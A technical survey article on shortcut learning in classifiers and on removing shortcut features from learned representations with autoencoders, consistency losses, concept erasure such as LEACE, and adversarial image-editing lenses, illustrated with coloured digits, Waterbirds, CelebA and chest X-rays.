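# Removing shortcut features from learned representations with autoencoders and consistency losses

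## Shortcut features, autoencoders and the coloured-digit example

Shortcut learning happens when a classifier relies on a feature that predicts the label in its training data but not under the conditions where people will use the classifier. This is called a shortcut feature, and the feature the designers wanted the classifier to use is called the core feature. For example, the designers may want a classifier to recognise a handwritten digit by its shape rather than the colour of its ink. One family of remedies changes what the classifier receives. An encoder turns each input into a vector, called the latent code, and a decoder turns the code back into an input. Training shapes the code so that the part passed to the final classifier excludes the shortcut. Many of these methods use consistency losses, which penalise differences between two outputs that should agree, such as the predictions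 for an image before and after a change of colour.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition of a shortcut, which is a decision rule that works on the training data and on new data from the same source but fails on data from a different source. In the paper's toy example, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left of the image, and moons in the other two corners. A small network learned to classify the shapes by position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed. An ordinary held-out test set would not have revealed this, because its images follow the same pattern of positions as the training data.

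### A case from chest X-rays

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, and tested them on X-rays from a third, in Indiana. They scored each network by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without, so guessing scores 0.5. The network trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

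Much of the higher score seems to have come from telling the hospitals apart. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking the X-rays by hospital alone scores 0.861. That information is useless within a single hospital, where the same network scored only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH).

To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues drew cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in each hospital's share of the pneumonia cases. When prevalence was 5% at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When prevalence was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana supplied only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are rough, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is far too large for the small sample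 to explain.

This study is best remembered for the metal token that technicians place on the patient, which appears in a corner of the image. The heat maps that highlight the token come from a separate network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital. It was correct for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. Retellings, including the one by Geirhos and colleagues, tend to treat the two networks as one. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* provides more direct evidence for COVID-19. It reports that heat maps of the disease models themselves often highlight the markers for left and right.

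When Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, about 36 of them on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so painting over the token would not have solved the problem. A shortcut spread across so much of the image is hard to remove from the pixels, which is one reason to try removing it from a learned code instead.

### Autoencoders and the variational autoencoder

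An autoencoder consists of two neural networks trained together. The encoder $E$ maps an input $x$ to a code $z = E(x)$, usually much shorter than $x$, and the decoder $D$ maps the code to a reconstruction $D(z)$. Training uses no labels and minimises a reconstruction loss, such as the squared pixel difference $\lVert x - D(E(x)) \rVert^2$. A short code cannot hold a full copy of the image, so the encoder has to keep the information that most reduces the reconstruction error.

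Most of the methods in this field start from the variational autoencoder, or VAE, for which Kingma and Welling's *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) is the standard tutorial. Its encoder outputs a normal distribution $q(z|x)$ instead of a single code, with a mean $\mu_j(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j(x)$ for each coordinate $j$. Training draws a code from it by computing $z_j = \mu_j(x) + \sigma_j(x)\,\varepsilon_j$, where $\varepsilon_j$ is standard normal noise. Writing the draw this way (the "reparameterization trick") keeps the randomness outside the network, so that gradients can flow back through $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The decoder then assigns a probability $p(x|z)$ to the original image, and the loss for that image is

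$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss: it is large when the decoder, given the code, finds the actual image improbable. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution lies from a fixed prior $p(z)$, normally a standard normal distribution. In that case it equals

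$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \log \sigma_j^2 - 1\big).$$

A coordinate contributes zero to this sum only if $\mu_j = 0$ and $\sigma_j = 1$, which makes it noise with no information about the image. The KL term therefore penalizes information in the code, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $\beta = 1$ the loss is the negative of the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a lower bound on $\log p(x)$. Researchers often raise $\beta$ above 1 in the hope of disentanglement, where different factors of the data end up in different parts of the code.

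### Coloured digits

The standard test case is ColoredMNIST, which *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) created from MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits.

1. Give each image a provisional label: 0 for the digits 0–4, 1 for the digits 5–9.
2. Flip the provisional label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which the classifier has to predict.
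3. Copy the final label, flip the copy with probability $p$, and colour the digit red if the result is 1 and green if it is 0.

In the test set $p = 0.9$, so colour matches the label only 10% of the time. Arjovsky and colleagues used two training sets, with $p = 0.2$ and $p = 0.1$, because their method compares them. *Chroma-VAE* (Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) kept only the training set with $p = 0.1$, where colour matches the label 90% of the time. In this simpler version the images divide as follows.

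| Shape matches label | Colour matches label | Share of training set | Share of reversed test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 67.5% | 7.5% |
| yes | no | 7.5% | 67.5% |
| no | yes | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| no | no | 2.5% | 22.5% |

A classifier that uses only shape is right in the first two rows, which make up 75% of both the training set and the reversed test set. One that uses only colour is right in the first and third rows, which make up 90% of the training set and 10% of the reversed test set. Using both features is no more accurate in training than using colour alone. The two indicate different labels for 30% of the training images, and colour is right for three quarters of those. A red 7 has label 1 with probability 0.96 and a green 7 with probability 0.25, so the best guess always follows the colour, and shape affects only the confidence.

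Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, analysed the original pair of coloured-digit training sets by reducing each image to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. Colour determines the sign of the predictor with the lowest squared loss in training. On the test set, where the link between colour and label is reversed, this predictor is wrong 90% of the time and has a loss of 0.985, compared with 0.375 for a predictor based on shape and 0.5 for one that always outputs zero.

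Real networks behave much the same way. In experiments by Arjovsky and colleagues, a network trained in the ordinary way had 87.4% accuracy on the training sets and 17.1% on the reversed test. Colour alone would give 85% on the training sets if they are equal in size, so the network had presumably memorised some individual images as well. A network given the digits in greyscale scored 73.5% on the training sets and 73.0% on the reversed test.

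With these numbers, a pure colour classifier gets 10% on the reversed test, a classifier whose code has lost both colour and shape gets 50%, and a perfect shape classifier gets 75%. A score clearly above 75% would be a bad sign, because the classifier could reach it only by picking up the reversed colour rule.

An autoencoder on its own does not remove the colour shortcut. Colour affects every inked pixel, so the decoder needs it to reconstruct the image, and the code keeps it. Yang and colleagues trained a VAE without labels, then trained a classifier on its codes. The classifier scored 89.7% under the training conditions and 11.4% on the test where the link between colour and label was reversed. A classifier with no autoencoder scored 87.8% and 17.8%.

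### Groups and complete correlation

Much of this work uses two photographic datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, alongside the digits. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water or land. The label is the kind of bird (waterbird or landbird), and the shortcut is the background. In the training set, 95% of each kind have the matching background, while the test set splits each kind evenly between the two backgrounds. CelebA contains celebrity portraits. Its label is hair colour, blond or dark, and the shortcut is gender. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men.

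A group is one combination of label and shortcut value, which gives four groups in each dataset. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists their sizes.

| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| Dark-haired woman | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| Dark-haired man | 66,874 | 7,535 |
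| Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| Blond man | 1,387 | 180 |

In the CelebA training set, 98% of men have dark hair but only 24% of women are blond, so gender is a useful shortcut for predicting hair colour mainly when the person is a man.

Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate, $\min_g \mathrm{acc}(g)$. It exposes failures that an average hides. With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues measured 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA. Yet the same networks classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly in every group. Apparently they had memorised the rare images without learning anything from them that carried over to new ones. If the worst group in CelebA is the 180 blond men, a single photograph changes the 41.1% figure by more than half a percentage point.

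For the digits, researchers more often report out-of-distribution accuracy, meaning accuracy on data where the link between shortcut and label differs from training, as in the reversed test. All three datasets are still in use. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on each and on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels.

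The 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land are shortcut-conflicting examples, in which the shortcut points to the wrong label. They are the only evidence in the training set that background and bird are different things. The correlation is complete when a training set has no such examples. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) deliberately created this condition in *Diversify and Disambiguate* by deleting the minority groups from Waterbirds and CelebA.

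They argue that this case is harder because, under complete correlation, a classifier that uses the bird and one that uses the background can both reach zero training loss. The two make nearly identical predictions on any further data from the same source, so neither more such data nor a held-out test can separate them. In the coloured digits, by contrast, the noisy labels make colour the better predictor, so relying on colour lowers the training loss. Under complete correlation, both features give the same loss, and which one a network uses depends on the tendency of neural networks to settle on the simpler or more salient feature. On the altered Waterbirds, an ordinary two-network ensemble had a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%. Any method that does better has to use an assumption or information from outside the training set. Lee and colleagues used unlabelled images from the new conditions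 and a few labels.

### The basic plan

The autoencoder methods all learn a code, exclude the shortcut from it, and train the final classifier on what remains. Yang and colleagues describe the target as "everything but the shortcut". In the most common design, the code has two parts, $z = (z_s, z_c)$, with the shortcut in $z_s$. The decoder receives both parts because it needs colour as well as shape to redraw the digit, while the final classifier receives only $z_c$.

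Coloured digits are a useful test because the right answer is known in advance, even though converting the images to greyscale would remove the shortcut. A method that fails on them has little chance of removing hospital identity from an X-ray. Müller and Berens (2026) follow the same logic in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. They test code-splitting methods first on classifying digits as 0–4 or 5–9, with pen-stroke thickness as the shortcut, and then on medical images, including chest X-rays in which the patient's sex is the shortcut.

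Yang and colleagues freeze the encoder before training the final classifier. Otherwise, the classification loss would train the encoder to put colour into $z_c$, because colour is still the best predictor in the training data. Müller and Berens train the encoder and classifiers together, so they need to penalise statistical dependence between the two parts of the representation throughout training.

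Splitting the code does not by itself separate shape from colour, because a degenerate code, in which one part holds everything and the decoder ignores the other, can reconstruct the images just as well. It is also unclear what excluding colour should mean, because shape and colour indicate the same label in 70% of the training images. Even a code that held only shape would let a probe, a classifier trained afterwards on the fixed code, guess the colour correctly 70% of the time.

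## What it means for a code to exclude a feature

Whether a shape-only code excludes colour depends on the definition of "exclude", because a probe can correctly predict the colour of 70% of the training images from shape alone ($0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$). Researchers use at least four definitions, and a method can meet one perfectly while failing another.

### Four definitions and their tests

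Write $y$ for the label, $s$ for the shortcut feature, $z$ for the code that the final classifier receives, and $\perp$ for statistical independence.

1. Independence, $z \perp s$, means that the codes of red digits and of green digits have the same distribution. The test is to train a flexible probe to predict colour from the code and check that it does no better than chance on new images.
2. Independence given the label, $z \perp s \mid y$, means that the two distributions match among images with the same label. The test uses the same kind of probe, scored separately within each label.
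3. Guardedness means that no probe of a given class, such as the linear probes, predicts the shortcut better than a constant guess. For linear probes it is enough to check that the average code is the same for red and green digits.
4. Invariance means that the final prediction stays the same when the shortcut changes and everything else is held fixed. The test is to recolour each digit and compare the predictions.

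If a probe can recover the feature from the code, the feature has leaked, but a probe that fails may only have been too weak. The recolouring test works only when the feature can be changed on its own, as with a digit's colour. Nobody can retake an X-ray as if the patient had gone to another hospital. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, therefore looked for consequences of invariance that can be checked in ordinary data, and found the two independence conditions.

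Five simple codes show how the definitions differ on the coloured digits. "Agree" means that the digit is a red 5–9 or a green 0–4. For the fourth code, we assume that half the digits have thick strokes, regardless of their label and colour. The last column shows whether the code itself stays the same when a digit is recoloured. If it does, any prediction from the code is also invariant.

| Code | Independent of colour | Independent given the label | Guarded against linear probes | Unchanged by recolouring |
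|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape (0–4 or 5–9) | no | yes | no | yes |
| Whether shape and colour agree | yes | no | yes | no |
| ±1 for green, ±2 for red, with a random sign | no | no | yes | no |
| 1 for thick red or thin green digits, otherwise 0 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A constant | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Shape and colour agree in 70% of red digits and 70% of green ones, so the second code on its own carries no information about the colour. Among images with label 1, however, they agree in 75% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. In an extreme example from *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), the label and shortcut are independent coin flips and the code records only whether they differ. The code alone carries no information about the shortcut, but together with the label it determines the shortcut exactly.

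The fourth code passes every statistical test, yet recolouring any image reverses its code. This is possible because independence is a property of the distribution over many images, while invariance must hold for each image separately. Veitch and colleagues therefore treat the independence conditions as necessary for invariance but not sufficient.

A constant code passes every test of exclusion, but it is useless because it carries no information about the input. Zhang and Sugiyama (2023) use the same example in *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement* to argue that disentanglement requires a code both to separate the factors and to let a decoder recover them. For shortcut removal, the second requirement means that the code must keep the core feature.

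Invariance is also the only one of the four that concerns the prediction. A classifier can be invariant to colour even when the code stores colour explicitly, as long as the classifier gives colour no weight.

### Linear probes and LEACE

For linear probes, *LEACE* (2023) provides a complete theory and an exact method of removal. The name stands for "least-squares concept erasure". It proves that three conditions are equivalent:

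- no linear predictor of the shortcut has a lower expected loss than the best constant, for any convex loss;
- the average code is the same for every value of the shortcut;
- every coordinate of the code has zero covariance with the shortcut.

Because the loss is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that replacing each code with the average code of its colour cannot raise the expected loss of a linear predictor. If the two averages are equal, every image then has the same code and the predictor's output is constant, so some constant is at least as good as any linear predictor. If the averages differ, the best constant is not optimal for the usual cross-entropy loss, because adding a small weight along the difference between the averages lowers the loss.

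The method then edits each code by

$$r(z) = z - W^{+} P\, W\,(z - \mathbb{E}[z]).$$

The matrix $W$ whitens the code, rescaling it so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. $P$ projects onto the directions of the whitened code that covary with the shortcut, and $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening. For a shortcut with two values, the combined map removes a single direction. It moves the codes the least, in mean squared distance, of all affine maps that equalise the averages.

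*LEACE* tests the method on short biographies encoded by the language model BERT, with profession as the label and gender as the feature to remove. After the removal, logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance, and accuracy on profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The true positive rate is the share of a profession's members that the classifier recognises, and the typical gap in this rate between women and men fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the profession classifier on the edited codes raised the gap to 0.158. The basic plan also trains the final classifier on a finished code, so the same could happen there. Making the average codes for women and men equal overall does not control the gap, because the gap compares women and men within a profession, that is, given the label.

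The guarantee does not cover nonlinear probes. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an example in which a curved boundary still separates two groups of two points each after LEACE. Much information also remained when He and colleagues applied LEACE to codes of CelebA portraits from four pretrained image models, using 85 pairs of attributes. On new images, linear probes for the erased attribute had average AUCs of 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the model, while small neural networks had 0.863 to 0.903. Linear erasure may therefore be adequate when the final classifier is linear, but it offers little protection when that classifier is a neural network.

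Erasing a feature more thoroughly can damage the rest of the code. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), the erased concept became steadily harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions of the code. *LEACE* conjectures that blocking every nonlinear probe without damaging the code is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose. Reporting several kinds of leakage is a sensible response. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), for example, gives separate figures for linear probes, linear probes within each label, and nonlinear probes.

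### The cost of independence

Full independence conflicts with accuracy whenever the label is more common in one shortcut group than in the other, even though it looks like the safest target. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved this in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* for fairness, where the feature to exclude is an attribute such as gender.

Let $r_1$ be the share of red digits with label 1, and $r_0$ the share of green ones. If the prediction is independent of colour, it equals 1 for the same share $q$ of both groups. Within a group, the error rate is at least the difference between the share of predicted 1s and the share of actual 1s. Hence

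$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{red}} + \mathrm{err}_{\text{green}} \;\ge\; |r_1 - q| + |q - r_0| \;\ge\; |r_1 - r_0|.$$

In the coloured digits, 90% of red images and 10% of green images have label 1, so the error rates on red and green images sum to at least 80%. The colours are about equally common, so the overall error is at least 40% and accuracy is at most 60%, well below the 75% achievable from shape alone.

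The true ceiling is lower still. Reaching 60% would take a predictor that errs in only one direction within each colour, and the random flips in the labels rule this out. The best prediction that is independent of colour has an accuracy of 56.4%. One way to get there is to predict 1 for the following images:

- five sevenths of the red 5–9s and none of the red 0–4s;
- all of the green 5–9s and two sevenths of the green 0–4s.

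This gives a prediction of 1 for exactly half the digits of each colour. Enforcing independence has reversed the predictor's use of colour, not removed it. A green digit is now more likely to get a 1 than a red digit of the same shape, which offsets the surplus of 5–9s among the red digits. On the reversed test, where green usually means 1, this predictor scores 79.3%, above the 75% limit for a predictor that uses only shape.

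A code computed from shape alone cannot make this correction, which requires colour information. Since 70% of red digits and 30% of green digits are 5–9s, such a code can be independent of colour only if it has the same distribution for 0–4s as for 5–9s, and accuracy then falls to 50%.

Zhao and Gordon also measured the loss of accuracy on census data, where the task was to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women did, so if predictions are independent of gender, the two groups' error rates must sum to at least 0.197. As they increased the penalty on gender information in the code, the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions fell from 0.189 to 0.028, while the sum of the error rates rose from 0.275 to 0.360. When independence is only approximate, the bound drops by the size of the remaining gap, to about 0.17 here.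 The measured sum was far higher, so the bound is a poor guide to how much accuracy will be lost in practice.

### Conditioning on the label

Requiring the code to be independent of colour given the label removes this conflict. Two separate random flips determine whether the shape matches the label and whether the colour does, so among images with label 1, 75% of the red digits and 75% of the green digits are 5–9s. A shape-only code therefore satisfies the condition and keeps its 75% accuracy, while a code that stores colour violates the condition.

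No useful code can satisfy both conditions when the label rates differ. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove this by splitting each colour group by label. If the code is independent of colour given the label, then

$$p(z \mid \text{red}) - p(z \mid \text{green}) = (r_1 - r_0)\,\big[\,p(z \mid y{=}1) - p(z \mid y{=}0)\,\big].$$

Full independence makes the left side zero. Since $r_1 \neq r_0$, the bracket must also be zero, so the code carries no information about the label.

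They also show how much a prediction must depend on colour to carry a given amount of information about the label. For a yes-or-no prediction, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate within a colour group is at most $(\varepsilon + \rho)/|r_1 - r_0|$, where $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the colours in how often the prediction is 1, and $\rho$ is the larger of their differences in true and false positive rates. For the shape classifier, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate is $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$, $\varepsilon$ is $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$, and $\rho$ is zero. The limit is $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$, which equals the classifier's difference in rates, so the classifier depends on colour no more than its information about the label requires.

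The same conflict appears in hospital data. He and colleagues studied 19,237 chest X-rays in which the label was pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and the feature to remove was the chest tube that doctors use to treat it. About 88% of the X-rays with a tube showed pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. The researchers compared ordinary LEACE with their own variant, which equalises the average codes within each label instead of overall. The table gives AUCs for codes from RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays. The tube figures come from the better of a linear and a neural-network probe, and the within-label probe also receives the label.

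| Task | Original code | LEACE | Within-label LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier for pneumothorax | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Probe for the tube, all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Probe for the tube, within each label | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

After ordinary LEACE, the tube is still easy to detect within each label, but two common checks don't reveal this. A linear probe scores exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the erasure, and the probe on all images scores less than the 0.886 that the diagnosis alone would give. Treated cases also became harder for the linear classifier to recognise than untreated ones, the same kind of overcorrection as the backwards colour rule. The within-label variant leaves about as much leakage but reduces accuracy far less. These results cover only one pair of features, though, and on CelebA the variant had a clear advantage only where the two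 attributes were strongly associated. Neither version prevents nonlinear probes from detecting the erased feature.

Veitch and colleagues show that whether to condition on the label depends on how the data arose. Suppose the task is to predict a film's star rating from the text of a review, with genre as the shortcut. The rating influences the text, and an invariant prediction is independent of genre given the rating. If the task is instead to predict how many readers will mark a product review as helpful, with the review's sentiment as the shortcut, the text influences the label. When sentiment and helpfulness are linked only because both depend on something else, such as the type of product, an invariant prediction is independent of sentiment without conditioning on helpfulness. Enforcing the wrong condition can discard useful information or fail to produce invariance.

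In the coloured digits, colour is generated from the label, so conditioning on the label is correct. It would stop working if, among images with label 1, most red digits were 7s and most green ones were 5s, because the exact shape would then predict the colour. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly warn that methods that match codes within each label across training sets could solve the coloured digits but would fail if the mix of digits changed from one set to another.

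### Complete correlation and rebalancing

If every digit with label 1 is red and every digit with label 0 is green, colour is constant within each label. Every code is then independent of colour given the label, even one that stores only colour, so the condition excludes nothing. Requiring full independence also fails, because colour and label are the same variable in this training set and removing colour removes the label. The gap in label rates is now 1, so the bound limits accuracy to 50%.

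*DISCO* (2025) states that all methods relying on observed data alone need every value of the shortcut to occur with every label, however rarely. Invariance is still meaningful when the shortcut and label are completely correlated, because recolouring a digit creates the missing combination, but someone must know how to make that change.

With only a few shortcut-conflicting examples, the conditional constraint is meaningful but not reliable. Only 170 of the chest X-rays showed a tube without pneumothorax. Each time He and colleagues fitted the within-label erasure, they had about 100 of these X-rays from which to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions.

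The other way out is to rebalance the data, which leaves the definition alone and changes the distribution to which it applies. Give each image the weight

$$w(y, s) = \frac{p(y)\,p(s)}{p(y, s)}.$$

In the weighted data, the label and the shortcut are independent. For the coloured digits, images whose colour matches the label get a weight of 0.56 and the others get a weight of 5. Shape and colour then agree $0.75 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 50\%$ of the time, so a probe can predict colour from a shape-only code no better than chance. The gap in label rates is zero, and the bound no longer restricts accuracy. A shape-only code therefore satisfies both independence conditions.

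In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) apply this principle to Waterbirds, where it helped them raise worst-group accuracy. They penalise dependence between the bird and background parts of the code only on a training set resampled so that all four groups are equally common, because birds and backgrounds are correlated in the original data and the two parts of the code should be too. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (2022) reaches a related result for methods that divide the training data into groups and look for a predictor that behaves consistently across them. Unless the labels occur in the same proportions in every group, a predictor that satisfies this consistency constraint cannot be independent of the shortcut given the label.

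Rebalancing requires a record of the shortcut's value for each training image. Every group must also contain some images, because weighting cannot fill an empty group, and the rare groups need enough different ones. The effective sample size of the weighted digits, by the usual formula $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, is about 36% of the number of images. On Waterbirds, making the groups equal means weighting each of the 56 waterbirds on land about 62 times as heavily as each landbird on land. A network can still memorise those 56 images, because weighting adds no new ones.

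## Deciding which feature is the shortcut

The definitions and tests so far assume that someone has already named the shortcut. Often nobody has. A hospital may keep no record of which markers appear on its X-rays, for example. Several methods therefore use an ordinary classifier to find the shortcut, on the following reasoning:

1. A classifier relies on the easiest feature that predicts the label.
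2. The easiest predictive feature is the unwanted one.
3. Removing what the classifier relies on therefore removes the shortcut.

### Is the easiest feature the unwanted one?

There is good evidence that networks prefer easy features. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) reports an experiment on drawings of simple shapes in which colour, shape, scale and orientation predicted the label equally well. Every type of network tested relied overwhelmingly on colour. On photographs of faces, the networks had a weaker preference, generally relying more on ethnicity than on gender or age. None of those three features fully explained the networks' accuracy, so the networks probably also used something that nobody had labelled.

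An easy feature does no harm unless it also predicts the label well. In *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations* (2022), when a digit's colour matched its label 99.9% of the time, the networks' accuracy at recognising the digit fell to 10%, which is chance for ten digits. The networks still learned to recognise the digit when the colour matched less reliably.

The claim that the easiest feature is the unwanted one is less secure. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) argues, as a rule of thumb, that a simple solution to a complex problem probably depends on something superficial. Its method first trains a small network, then gives less weight to the images that network classifies easily. Which images count as easy depends on the size chosen for the small network. If it has too much capacity, it also learns useful features, and the weighting suppresses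 them.

*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) tests this directly by swapping the wanted and unwanted features. It uses digits in ten colours, and small photographs with ten types of corruption such as noise or blur. In 99% of the training images, the two features match. The table shows accuracy on test images where they are unrelated.

| Wanted feature | Unwanted feature | Trained on correlated data | Trained on uncorrelated data |
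|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Colour | 50.34% | 96.41% |
| Colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100.0% |
| Object | Corruption | 22.72% | 80.00% |
| Corruption | Object | 98.34% | 99.62% |

When colour is the core feature and the digit is the shortcut, ordinary training works almost perfectly. A method that removed whatever the classifier relied on would erase colour and keep the digit. Yet the labels for this task differ from those for the digit task on only 1% of the training images.

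Nam and colleagues found that when the easy feature was the unwanted one, the loss on the few shortcut-conflicting images rose at first and fell only after the network had fitted the rest. When the easy feature was the wanted one, the loss curves for these images and the rest were almost indistinguishable. A group of persistently hard examples therefore suggests that the labels record something other than the easy feature.

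Noisy labels can reverse this clue. In Yang and colleagues' version of the two-colour digits, colour doesn't match the label in 10% of the training images and shape doesn't in 25%, so shape appears to have more exceptions.

### The lens

In *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2020), Minderer, Bachem and colleagues put an image-editing network, which they call a lens, in front of the network that learns features. They use self-supervised learning, where a program generates the training labels. For example, the program rotates photographs and the network has to predict the angle. This task is meant to teach the network about objects, but the network can also work out the angle from a watermark.

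Let $G(x)$ be the edited image, $F$ the feature network with its prediction layer, and $y$ the generated label. The two networks train together on opposing objectives:

$$\min_F \sum_i \ell\big(F(G(x_i)), y_i\big), \qquad \min_G \; -\sum_i \ell\big(F(G(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_i \lVert x_i - G(x_i)\rVert^2 .$$

The feature network $F$ is trained to predict the label, and the lens is trained to make this harder. In a variant for classification tasks, the lens is instead trained to push the prediction towards the class to which $F$ assigns the lowest probability. The lens is shaped like an autoencoder, with extra connections that carry fine detail past the narrow middle, so it can easily copy the image unchanged.

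Without the reconstruction term, the lens could output a blank image. The term pushes the lens towards changes that hinder the task most while altering the image least, and $\lambda$ controls how much the lens can alter. On a photograph of a dog, a lens trained to hinder rotation prediction changed the eyes and nose even at $\lambda = 2560$, but changed the legs only at lower values such as 320.

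A dog's eyes are an easy clue to its orientation, but they are also useful for recognising a dog. Minderer and colleagues accept that nobody can know in advance whether a later task will need a feature the lens removes, so they compute features from both the edited and the original image and pass both sets to the classifier.

This safeguard suits their setting because a watermark that reveals the rotation usually carries little information about the object. It would fail on the coloured digits, where colour predicts the final label, because features from the original image would make colour available to the final classifier again.

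The lens worked very well on artificial shortcuts. On small photographs with an added arrow that revealed the rotation, features from ordinary training gave only 17.8% accuracy in classifying objects. The lens raised this to 76.8%, compared with 81.8% for features learned from clean images. With an added colour fringe, the lens raised accuracy from 19.3% to 73.5%.

The gains on ordinary photographs were smaller. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, accuracy rose by 1.8 to 3.7 percentage points across four self-supervised tasks. Most of the gain remained when the classifier received only the features from edited images.

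The lens did not help SimCLR, a stronger self-supervised method, on ImageNet. Any amount of editing lowered accuracy from the original 68.9%, perhaps because SimCLR already blurs images and changes their colours during training. However, the lens raised SimCLR's average score on 19 other tasks from 48.8 to 51.5.

The reconstruction term only partly protects the core feature. Suppose that each inked pixel of a digit is pure red, $(1,0,0)$, or pure green, $(0,1,0)$. Moving a pixel halfway between the two colours hides its colour and adds 0.5 to the squared reconstruction error. Blacking it out adds 1, so hiding the colour of a whole digit adds less error than erasing the digit. But a few extra strokes can turn a 3 into an 8, and these may add less error than recolouring the whole digit.

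At the start, the lens leaves shape alone mainly because the classifier doesn't use it, so changing it wouldn't improve the lens's training objective. Once the lens has hidden the colour, the classifier has to use shape, and training then pushes the lens to alter shape too.

### A supervised test of the lens

Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, adapted the lens to ordinary classification. They replaced the assumption that shortcuts are easy with a more specific one, that shortcuts cover a smaller area than real features. Their lens has two parts. One outputs a mask $M$ with values between 0 and 1, and the other outputs replacement pixels $R$. The edited image is

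$$x' = M \odot R + (1 - M) \odot x,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. As before, the classifier minimises its classification loss and the lens maximises it. The lens also pays a penalty of $\lambda\,[\max(\rho, \bar M) - \rho]$, where $\bar M$ is the average of the mask. It can therefore change a share $\rho$ of the image for free.

They trained on images with added shortcuts and tested on clean ones. The ImageNet task had only two classes, geese and pelicans.

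| Images | Added shortcut | Without lens | With lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 75.1% | 76.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dot whose colour gives the class | 28.5% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dot whose position gives the class | 41.9% | 69.0% |
| ImageNet | None | 78.9% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet | Logo | 51.9% | 74.1% |
| ImageNet | Watermark across the image | 52.4% | 61.0% |

The lens recovered most of the accuracy lost to dots and logos and reduced accuracy only slightly when there was no shortcut. It recovered only about a third of the accuracy lost to the watermark, which stretches across the whole image. The best $\rho$ for the position dot was 2.5%, roughly the share of the image that the dot covers, so the designer needs some idea of the shortcut's size.

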